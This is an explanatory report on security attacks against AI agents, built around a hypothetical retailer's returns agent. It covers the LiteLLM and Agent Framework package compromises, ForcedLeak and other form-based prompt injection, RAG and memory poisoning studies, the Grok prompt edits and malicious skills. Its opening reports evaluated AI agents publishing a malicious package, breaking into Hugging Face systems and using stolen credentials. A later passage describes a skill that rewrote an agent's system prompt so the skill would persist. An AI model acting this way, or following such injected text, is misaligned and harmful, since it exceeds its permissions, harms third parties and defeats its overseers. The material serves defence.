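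Strangers can also claim the names of software packages. SC Media (2026) summarises an incident review by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes security guidance. In one incident, an Anthropic model under evaluation found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In one case, a security scanner installed the package and exposed credentials that the model then used to enter a security vendor's systems.

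### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Anyone who downloads a model also relies on the site to deliver the file the author uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems with a malicious dataset that ran code when the site's servers processed it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. According to SC Media's summary of the OWASP review, the agents ran code on 41 production dataset workers (servers that process uploaded datasets) and reached private repositories and credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis on a personal website that draws on Hugging Face's later technical report, adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets and a stored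 secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The finding about models is weaker than this verification because it depends on how much the logs recorded. According to the later analysis, the agents had obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped. The public models were therefore probably unaffected, even though the agents had more than read access.

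A retailer that had recorded its model's hash before the intrusion could check this for itself by downloading the model again and comparing the hashes. The company's general advice to users was to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. It can also run as a gateway, a separate server that all of a company's requests pass through. The returns agent might use it to switch to another model when its usual one is unavailable. The gateway would then hold the retailer's key for each model provider, making it a good target for theft. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), citing the statistics site pypistats.org, reports 95 million downloads in the month before the attack.

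The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that someone had compromised. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy to check the code and downloaded it without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain what they believe happened next. All steps of the build shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing releases were stored as environment variables, which are settings that programs running there can read. The compromised scanner read the credentials, and the attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, leaving the public source code untouched.

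Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a startup file ending in .pth, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). Whenever Python starts, it reads the .pth files in its folder of installed packages. These files normally list other folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that imports a module. Any Python program in the same environment would therefore set off the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

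According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables, keys for logging in to other computers, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file caused Python processes to multiply until a computer at the research company FutureSearch crashed. According to Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch had discovered the compromise by 11:48. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion and that the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". Integrity360 attributes both actions to the attackers, who had taken over maintainers' accounts.

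The accounts disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, which would mean PyPI blocked them at roughly 11:19, before FutureSearch noticed anything. Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the first upload, which fits the other events better. At an even rate, 95 million downloads a month is about 132,000 an hour, which gives roughly 88,000 downloads for the shorter period and 394,000 for the longer one. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, so neither figure is a count of victims. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check.

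LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, used fixed versions of its components, so users of the image were not affected. A retailer that had never heard of LiteLLM could still have been affected, because some agent frameworks install it automatically.

### Mercor and the use of stolen keys

Press reports have linked a breach at Mercor, the data vendor, to the March compromise. LiteLLM's own accounts do not mention Mercor, and outsiders can rarely confirm which stolen key gave access to which system. If the link is right, the compromise spread from a security scanner to a software library and then to a company that sells training data to model developers. The reported breach is not evidence that anyone altered ratings or other training data.

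Stolen keys can still be used long after the malicious package is removed. The security company CloudSEK, which attributes the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, warns that copied credentials can work for weeks or months unless their owners replace them, according to Business Standard. Unit 42 also told the newspaper that thieves sell access to AI models through resellers, and that some companies lost millions of dollars in charges before they noticed.

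Attackers can also use stolen credentials to publish the next malicious package. According to press reports cited by the SANS Internet Storm Center, credentials stolen in an attack on 11 May 2026 led to a malicious extension for a popular code editor, published on 18 May from a verified publisher's account.

### LiteLLM again in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the March attack, in which someone with a stolen password uploaded a package from outside. It separated the build steps, started signing its Docker images, and began moving to publishing credentials that expire quickly. These changes made the attack harder to repeat.

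In October, the attackers used the release system itself. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) quotes Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, as saying that the attackers acted through three engineers' GitHub accounts, apparently with stolen access tokens. They used one account to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it. This met the requirement for two people to agree, because the software could check only that two accounts had agreed. At the time of the report, LiteLLM did not know how the attackers had obtained the tokens. It revoked them and temporarily removed all but one user from its GitHub organisation.

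The malicious release included Docker images as well as Python packages, so the official image, which had been safe in March, was now a risk to anyone who updated. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and login files for AI development tools, and on a LiteLLM gateway it also looked for saved model keys.

A second program contacted a GitHub page every hour and ran whatever code the attacker provided. Every prompt and reply passes through the LiteLLM gateway, so besides stealing information, this code could change a model's reply before it reaches the returns agent and replace a refusal with a call to issue a refund. The Hacker News does not describe any such tampering. The retailer would struggle to detect it, because its own records might show the altered reply as the model's answer.

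### The Agent Framework releases of November 2026

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions on PyPI from the project's official account. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI blocked version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Version 1.26.2 appeared two minutes later and stayed up for about eight minutes, so the attacker still had access after the first release was blocked.

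Both versions used a .pth startup file, as the LiteLLM malware had. They installed the genuine core of the framework, so agents built with it kept working. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malicious code searched environment variables and credential files and read the settings of up to 300 other running processes.

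It also requested new credentials. Programs that run in a cloud service often have no stored password and instead request a temporary token, which the service grants based on the identity of the machine or build job. The malware ran on the same machine, so it could make the same request. Both versions requested tokens for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the second also requested tokens from GitHub's build service.

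None of these attempts is confirmed to have succeeded. StepSecurity, one of the three security companies that caught the releases, told Help Net Security there was no confirmation that any service had issued a token. TechRadar reports no confirmed theft from a developer. It is unclear how the attacker got the right to publish. Microsoft closed the framework's source code repository as a precaution, and at the end of November it still could not say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

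The attack was probably smaller than the download figures suggest. OX Security, another of the three companies, counted 192,534 downloads a month across all versions. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on an average of 287 an hour. That estimate matches the 31 minutes the first version was available, and including the second version's eight minutes raises it to about 187. Automated systems probably account for some of these downloads, and users who had set their software to stay on an older version would not have received the new ones. Even a few downloads can matter if one of the computers belongs to a company that publishes software.

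### Which defences would have worked

The table shows how four precautions by a retailer would have fared against the three software compromises.

| Precaution | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on an older, fixed version | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Internal mirror with a delay of one day | Blocks it | Probably blocks it | Blocks it |
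| Checking that the project's own system built the release | Blocks it | Probably fails | Unknown |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits later use | Limits later use | Limits later use, but not immediate use |

Programmers fix versions with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and often its hash. A lock file from the day before the malicious releases of Agent Framework would have named version 1.26.0, and the installer would have ignored anything newer. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have protected users, because the malicious releases came from the real publisher, but that is true only for someone who updated the lock file while those releases were available. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* gives the better advice to fix exact versions and check hashes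 where possible.

Pinning software to fixed versions works only if it covers everything that runs. LiteLLM had pinned versions for its Docker image but not for the scanner in its build system. Pinning also only postpones the risk from new versions, because someone eventually has to update to repair faults in the old ones.

An internal mirror makes downloading packages safer. The retailer's computers download packages only from its own server, which holds approved versions. If the server waits a day before accepting a new release, other people have time to find any malware in it. A one-day wait would have been enough in March and November, when PyPI removed the malicious packages within hours. LiteLLM now plans a waiting period for the packages it uses.

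The delay works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Security companies caught the November releases by examining new packages, which they can do without waiting for a victim. The March discovery depended on a bug, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. Malware that stayed inactive for its first week could also outlast a short delay if scanners missed it. The retailer also needs a way to let urgent security fixes through early, and an attacker could try to pass off a malicious release as one.

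### What a signature proves

To sign a release, the publisher calculates the file's hash and combines it with a private key that only the publisher should have:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show what the file does, so even a credential stealer can have a valid signature.

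How much the check helps depends on where the attacker enters. If LiteLLM had signed its releases before March, the packages uploaded from outside would have lacked a valid signature, provided the signing key was not stored in the build environment with the other secrets. A similar check would have exposed the May 2026 attack on another Microsoft package, for Azure Durable Functions. StepSecurity found that the package's three malicious versions had no matching release or build in Microsoft's GitHub repository. Someone had published them with Microsoft's real credentials, so checking only the publisher's name would not have revealed the attack.

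In October, LiteLLM's release system ran the attackers' commands. LiteLLM says it has signed every Docker image since version 1.83.0 with the same key. If the system also signed the malicious images, a retailer that verified them would have correctly confirmed that they came from LiteLLM.

The public key has to be trustworthy as well. If an attacker controls the project's repository, a retailer that fetches the key from the current version could receive the attacker's key. LiteLLM recommends taking the key from a particular commit, because nobody can change a commit's contents without changing its fingerprint.

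### Credentials that expire

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. The attackers in March stole long-lived publishing passwords, and ones that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to them. Similarly, if a user of the package changes a database password every hour, a stolen copy will no longer work when the thief sells it a week later.

They help less against malware that acts immediately or requests its own tokens. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system that can request tokens from a cloud provider "is itself a credential". Replacing every stored password wouldn't remove that ability. StepSecurity adds that changing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued, so affected companies should also review what their machines are allowed to request.

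Paulsen recommends deleting each build environment after use and allowing connections only to approved addresses. The stealer in the Microsoft package sent its data to a public service for testing web requests, which a returns agent has no reason to contact. The retailer can also separate the machines that test the agent from the one that runs it. If the test machines can't request a token for the payment provider, a malicious package that reaches only those machines can't issue refunds.

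## Back-end databases: a web form that reached a Salesforce agent

A company can choose its model and software suppliers, but it can't fully control who writes to its databases, because an attacker may only need to fill in a public form.

ForcedLeak is a flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work with data in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) software. This software holds a business's contacts, sales and correspondence. The security company Noma found the flaw in July 2025, and *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of Noma's full report. The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves each entry in a public web form as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 on the standard ten-point scale.

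### One lead, from the form to the leak

Noma's researchers switched on Web-to-Lead and looked for a field with enough room for detailed instructions. The description field held 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, while the name, company and email fields held 40 to 80 each.

They wrote a list of questions in that field, as a curious customer might. They included some harmless questions, but also asked for the number of leads in the database and the leads' email addresses. They ended the list with a request to add an image to the answer and put the email addresses in the image's web address. Salesforce stored all of this as an ordinary lead, and it had no effect until somebody asked the agent about the lead.

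The researchers then acted as the employee and asked Agentforce to check the lead by name, answer its questions and draft an email with the results. The agent searched the CRM for the other leads' email addresses and wrote them into the image's URL as instructed. To display an image, a browser has to request it from the server at that URL, so the request sent the email addresses to the server without the employee having to click on anything.

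Browsers normally restrict such requests through a content security policy, in which a website can list the domains that its pages may load images from. Salesforce's list included a domain that looked like one of its own but whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5, and the employee's browser then treated Noma's server as an approved source.

Noma's report describes the employee's request as a standard one. The request is plausible, but it included an instruction to answer the lead's questions. That made the attack easier, because it gave an agent following the employee's wishes some reason to act on the text in the record. The report does not say whether the attack would also have worked with a narrower request, such as one for a summary. Even so, a sensible employee who asks for a reply to one lead would not intend to let that lead read everyone else's details.

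Noma also treats it as a warning sign that Agentforce would answer a question about mixing colours, which has nothing to do with sales. This seems less important, because an agent that refused to discuss colours could still have leaked the email addresses, since looking up leads was part of its job.

The demonstration extracted email addresses. Noma's report lists much worse possible outcomes, including altered records and access to connected business systems, but Noma did not test them.

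### What Salesforce fixed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce bought back the domain. From 8 September, it enforced a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output, according to The Register (2025). Noma published its findings on 25 September.

Both measures block the route for sending data out, but neither stops an agent from obeying text in a lead. Salesforce described the list as a defence for use "after a successful prompt injection". It called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" in a statement quoted in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

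Buying back the domain alone would probably not have been enough. The content security policy that Noma printed also approved every address under Amazon's cloud hosting domain, where anyone can rent space. Approving a domain means trusting everyone who can put a server or a page on it. Salesforce has since made at least one product stricter. According to its *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, Agentforce Coworker removes web addresses from its output until an administrator approves them. But the example in the instructions approves all of Google Docs, which also hosts documents by strangers.

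In August 2025, before the disclosure, Salesforce announced another precaution. Its *Security Advisories* describe a change that makes agents ask for confirmation before actions such as updating contact details, canceling an order or resetting a password. The advisories mention prompt injection but not ForcedLeak, and the change probably would not have prevented it, since Noma's attack only needed the agent to read records and write an answer. Confirmation also won't stop an attacker posing as a customer if our returns agent asks the customer to confirm the refund.

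It is not publicly known whether an attacker used ForcedLeak before the fix. Salesforce declined to answer when The Register asked, and Noma's report mentions no victims. Noma advises companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, which is sensible because the fix did not delete any that an attacker had already planted.

### Two more ways out

Zenity (2025) had already shown in August 2025 that support forms could be used to attack Einstein, another Salesforce assistant. Instructions planted through the forms could sit unnoticed in CRM records until a user's question led Einstein to retrieve them, and could then make it corrupt records.

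After the ForcedLeak fix, researchers kept using the web form for prompt injection and looked for other ways to get data out. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security got an Agentforce agent to email lead records to an outside address. A single form entry could extract many records at once. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration method "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve emails. Capsule objected that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce later made approval the default for emails, according to Claw Times (2026), which cites VentureBeat.

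Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where text submitted through a SharePoint form could make an agent email out customer data. Microsoft's safety system flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and patched it in January 2026. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent the leak, while CSO Online says only that Microsoft fixed the problem.

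In September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, which bypassed the trusted address list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, a form entry made the agent collect company names and deal sizes and leak them through DNS. Whoever runs a domain can see lookups for it, so a lookup can deliver stolen data included in the domain name. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

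Noma, like Zenity, sells security products, but Salesforce changed its own products after each report, which suggests that the flaws were real. In the year after the first fix, researchers found two more ways to get data out, and text from the form could still steer the agent. This suggests that blocking such routes one at a time is slow.

### How an agent finds a passage

In ForcedLeak, the employee asked for a lead by name, so the agent was certain to read the planted text. An agent that answers questions from a large collection of documents usually has no name to look up, so it searches by similarity instead.

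The software first turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and compares the two lists, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |q| is the length of q (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) gets 15 / 25 = 0.60. The software ranks all passages this way and gives the model the top few, often five. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

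To change an answer, a poisoned passage must meet two conditions. It must rank high enough for the software to retrieve it, and it must then persuade the model. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, if retrieved)

If a system retrieves an attacker's passage 90% of the time and the passage has the intended effect on the model in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time.

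Suppose the returns agent searches the retailer's policy documents together with product pages on which anyone may post answers. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days. An attacker posts two false answers, and a customer asks whether a water bottle can go back after 60 days. The software retrieves these five passages:

| Rank | Passage | Writer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the question, then gives a limit of 90 days | Stranger | 0.98 |
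| 2 | Returns policy: 30 days for all goods | Retailer | 0.96 |
| 3 | Says bottles have a special limit of 90 days | Stranger | 0.93 |
| 4 | How to report a damaged item | Retailer | 0.80 |
| 5 | When couriers collect parcels | Retailer | 0.60 |

The two posts have pushed out the next passage, at 0.58, which is the retailer's statement that it makes no exceptions to the 30-day limit. If the model receives only the text, it has two passages supporting 90 days and one supporting 30, and the special rule for bottles seems to explain the conflict. With five posts like the one at the top, it would not receive the 30-day rule.

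Both posts make a false statement of fact, and the agent is supposed to use facts from its database. Because neither post contains an instruction, a filter that looks for instructions would not catch them.

### PoisonedRAG and later tests

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*, using three public collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts and 100 questions for each. For every question, they picked a wrong answer and added five poisoned texts. Each text had two parts, one for each condition. The first matched the question, and in the simpler version of the attack it just repeated the question. A language model wrote the second part to support the wrong answer.

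When the system retrieved five passages and used PaLM 2, a Google model, the simpler attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. The attacker did not need to know anything about the system's search model. Five texts among millions were enough because the software retrieves only the few passages closest to the question. A large database therefore offers little protection unless it contains good passages on the same question.

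The experiment's design favoured the attacker, though. The model received only five retrieved passages, and five poisoned texts could fill all of them, so it often had no evidence for the right answer. Retrieving 50 passages instead cut the success rate in one collection to about 40%. The attacker also knew the exact questions in advance. A customer's question about a late return might not retrieve the poisoned texts if it is worded unusually, although common questions are easy to guess.

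*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that needs only one poisoned text per question, so it can't rely on outnumbering accurate texts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard datasets but much less well on expanded versions, so the early figures probably overstate the danger to a large, well-documented database. The study also found that more elaborate systems, including agents that search repeatedly, were still vulnerable, and that none of the defences gave robust protection.

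Few companies would want to rely on expanding their databases. A returns policy should ideally state each rule once, in one place, which leaves few correct passages to contradict a single well-placed lie.

### Memory as a database that the agent writes

Many assistants keep a memory, a store of notes that they consult in later conversations so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. But the agent decides what to write there, often based on text from someone else, and has little reason to doubt its own notes when it reads them later.

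In 2026, Microsoft described companies that exploit this to advertise themselves. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows it, it may favour that company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

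Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests planted whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the links, so a website owner needs no technical skill to make them.

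These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours reported earlier. Its example of a finance director who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. However, the researchers looked mainly at links in emails, so they would have missed most buttons on ordinary web pages.

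Defences that treat outside text as untrusted are less effective against these buttons, because a button's request appears in the user's own input box as if the user had typed it. The ForcedLeak instructions, by contrast, came from a database record, which software can identify as someone else's writing. Microsoft recommends that companies search their email for AI assistant links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should catch the known examples, but a marketer can easily choose other words.

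When users share an agent's memory, a record planted by one user can affect everyone else. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, using agents that saved past requests and used similar ones as worked examples. The attacker, an ordinary user with no direct access to the memory, asked questions that led the agent to save faulty reasoning. Over 95% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and over 70% of the attacks then changed the agent's response to another user.

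*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents that handle health records and found it much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. This is probably because, as with documents, legitimate entries compete with poisoned ones for a place in the model's input. If so, a new agent with an empty memory is the most vulnerable. The paper also tested a defense that gives each entry a trust score and keeps only those above a threshold. The defense rejected nearly all entries when the threshold was strict and missed subtle attacks when it was loose.

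Our returns agent might save a note that a customer prefers vouchers. The retailer could safely allow this if the note applied only to that customer. But a customer could also try to talk the agent into saving a note about the returns policy. The agent has no good reason to learn its policy from customers, so the software should not let it save policy notes.

### Who may write, and what the model knows about the writer

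The simplest protection is to let fewer people write the text an agent relies on. In the water bottle example, the retailer could have the agent answer policy questions only from documents the retailer's staff wrote. The two false posts would then disappear from the results, and the passage about exceptions would return. The attacker would have to take over a staff account or persuade an employee to copy the lie into an official document.

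This doesn't work for return reasons or leads, since they exist to record what strangers say. The retailer can still limit what strangers enter. A menu with "damaged", "wrong size" and "changed my mind" gives the agent most of what it needs, and attackers can't use it to inject instructions if the server accepts only the listed values. Where customers need free text, a limit of 200 characters would block Noma's long list but not a short instruction. Sensitivity labels can keep some records away from the agent, but they are meant for secrets, which a poisoned record usually doesn't contain.

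A company that has to accept free text can mark its source. The database stores who wrote each record, and the software passes this to the model with the text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), a team at Microsoft, tested several ways of marking outside text in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. One method puts a special character between all the words of the outside text, so the model can distinguish it from other text throughout. In their experiments, marking cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

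Their attacks were not designed to defeat the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, including this one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. Marking is still worth having because it takes little effort and stops careless attacks, but a company can't count on it against someone who can try many versions of an attack.

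A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that makes decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from the outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks before each action whether the data may go where the action would send it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

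This should work well for summarizing a lead. The program would fetch one record and summarize it, and nothing in the record could add a search for other leads. The request in Noma's demonstration is harder because the employee wanted the agent to answer questions that appeared only in the record. The system would have to refuse, ask the employee, or let a stranger's questions determine what it looks up. If it allowed the lookup, its check on where data may go could still stop the email addresses from leaving.

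CaMeL would not help with the water bottle. The model that reads the posts would correctly report that they give a 90-day limit, and the program would use that number. Separating data from instructions protects against malicious instructions in the text, but not against false information. The retailer still has to decide which sources to trust, and it can do that without AI by checking the order date against the 30-day limit in its refund software.

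### Deleting a record and removing a backdoor

A retailer that finds a poisoned record can delete it and ask the same question again. If the false passage is no longer retrieved, the record can't influence the answer. By contrast, Boisvert and colleagues' trained backdoor survived further training on clean examples, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether such a backdoor is gone.

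Deleting the false claim is simple only if the retailer finds every copy. The search software keeps embeddings and often the text of each passage in a separate index, which may not update immediately. The agent may also have copied the claim into its memory, a customer's file or a saved draft reply. A record of where each note came from makes these copies much easier to find. Without one, the retailer has to search for the claim itself, which agents may have reworded each time they summarised it.

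The first record can also be hard to find. The lead in ForcedLeak would have sat among thousands of others and done nothing until an employee asked about it. If no one did, the company might have kept it for years and then connected a new agent to the same database. Companies that plan to give an agent access to old records should therefore screen the text strangers submitted, including text written before there was an agent to attack, although few attackers would have had a reason to write injections then.

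If the retailer has already tuned a new model on conversations in which the agent followed the poisoned record, deleting the record won't fix that model. The retailer would also have to remove those conversations from the tuning data and tune again from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them.

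## Instructions and skills: an edited system prompt and the skills.sh campaign

An agent should treat a return reason or a sales lead only as data, so it has made a mistake if it obeys instructions in one. But it should obey its system prompt. If the retailer writes in the prompt that customers have 30 days to return goods, an agent that didn't accept this would be useless. Anyone who can edit the prompt therefore doesn't need to trick the model.

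Coding agents place similar trust in other written instructions, including configuration files in their working folder. OpenAI's Codex, for example, looks for a file called AGENTS.md when it starts. For skills, the agent's software first adds each skill's name, location and short description to the system prompt. The model then opens the full instructions only when it decides that the skill fits the task.

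Developers train models to rank text by its source, with the system prompt above the user's messages and both above the results of tool calls. This helps against instructions hidden in database records, which reach the model as tool results, but not against someone who can edit the system prompt. Skills don't fit the ranking well because strangers often write them, yet their purpose is to give instructions. Marking a skill as outside text, or keeping it away from the model that makes decisions, would make it useless.

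### The Grok edit of May 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of his social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, bypassing the company's existing review process for prompt changes. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the added text or name the person who made the change.

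Users noticed the same day. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer on the same subject. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear more often than intended. The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports that users shared screenshots. xAI did not say in its statement whether its own monitoring had also caught the problem.

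xAI reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and explained it late on Thursday 15 May. It promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The added checks matter most because this was the second such edit in about three months. In February, an employee had changed Grok's instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder said this person had not asked anyone for confirmation. A review offers little protection if employees can skip it, so the software that runs the chatbot could refuse any prompt that a second person has not approved. However, the October attack on LiteLLM showed that two approving accounts may belong to one attacker.

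Publishing the prompt helps only if the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI quoted from the faulty prompt had never appeared in the published versions, which xAI was updating by hand.

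The May edit was easy to spot because it affected unrelated conversations on a public website. If someone edited the returns agent's prompt to approve every refund to one delivery address, only a few private conversations would change. The retailer could still catch this edit with software that regularly compares the running prompt with the approved copy. Restoring that copy would remove the problem at once.

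Asking a chatbot who changed its prompt is unreliable because it has no record of who edited its instructions. Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompt, but xAI had already posted its own account.

### Copied skills on skills.sh

An outsider can get instructions into an agent by publishing a skill. The public registry skills.sh, run by the cloud company Vercel, lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign there in July 2026 that imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

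On 2 July, the attacker registered a misspelling of Paperclip's name as a web domain. The attacker also created a GitHub organisation with the real one's name preceded by "get", and copied Paperclip's source code there, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were gathering installs on skills.sh. On 11 July, the day they ranked eighth on the registry's trending list, the attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places.

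The guide was presented as the only supported way to install Paperclip. One step had the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program checked 127 locations for passwords, login keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker.

A person who checked the main skill files would have seen only ordinary tasks. Skill authors often split instructions across several files so that the model reads only what it needs. The attacker put the harmful step in a file that agents were meant to open only when installing or starting Paperclip, and other skills in the family referred to it. The stealing program came from the attacker's server rather than the skill, so the attacker could replace it at any time without touching the registry.

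The same attacker also published two ordinary malicious packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one. The skills had been malicious for 21 days when Zenity Labs came across them on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. One campaign is a small sample, but the difference suggests that skill registries are much less closely watched than code registries.

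OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, independently supports part of this account. It describes the first PyPI package, based on reports from Amazon's scanner and an outside researcher. It lists the same collection address and records that the attacker quickly tested stolen credentials. The entry does not cover the skills. The evidence for those is Zenity Labs' own analysis, though the quick removal by both companies supports it.

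Deleting a malicious skill may not undo its effects. Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

### Installs and victims

By the time Zenity Labs reported the Paperclip skills, their install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were, though TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts the install total in its headline next to the word "victims".

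The counters record installs, and one user can produce many. A company that tests software on a fresh machine each time may install the same skill hundreds of times, for example. Adding up the counters also counts some installs more than once. On 11 July, six skills had 46,600 installs in total, an average of about 7,800, and the leading skill also had 7,800. The counts were therefore almost equal, probably because most users installed the whole family of six together. If that continued, 1.7 million installs of the six skills would equal about 280,000 installs of the family, which fits the counts of nearly 300,000 that Zenity Labs saw on individual skills.

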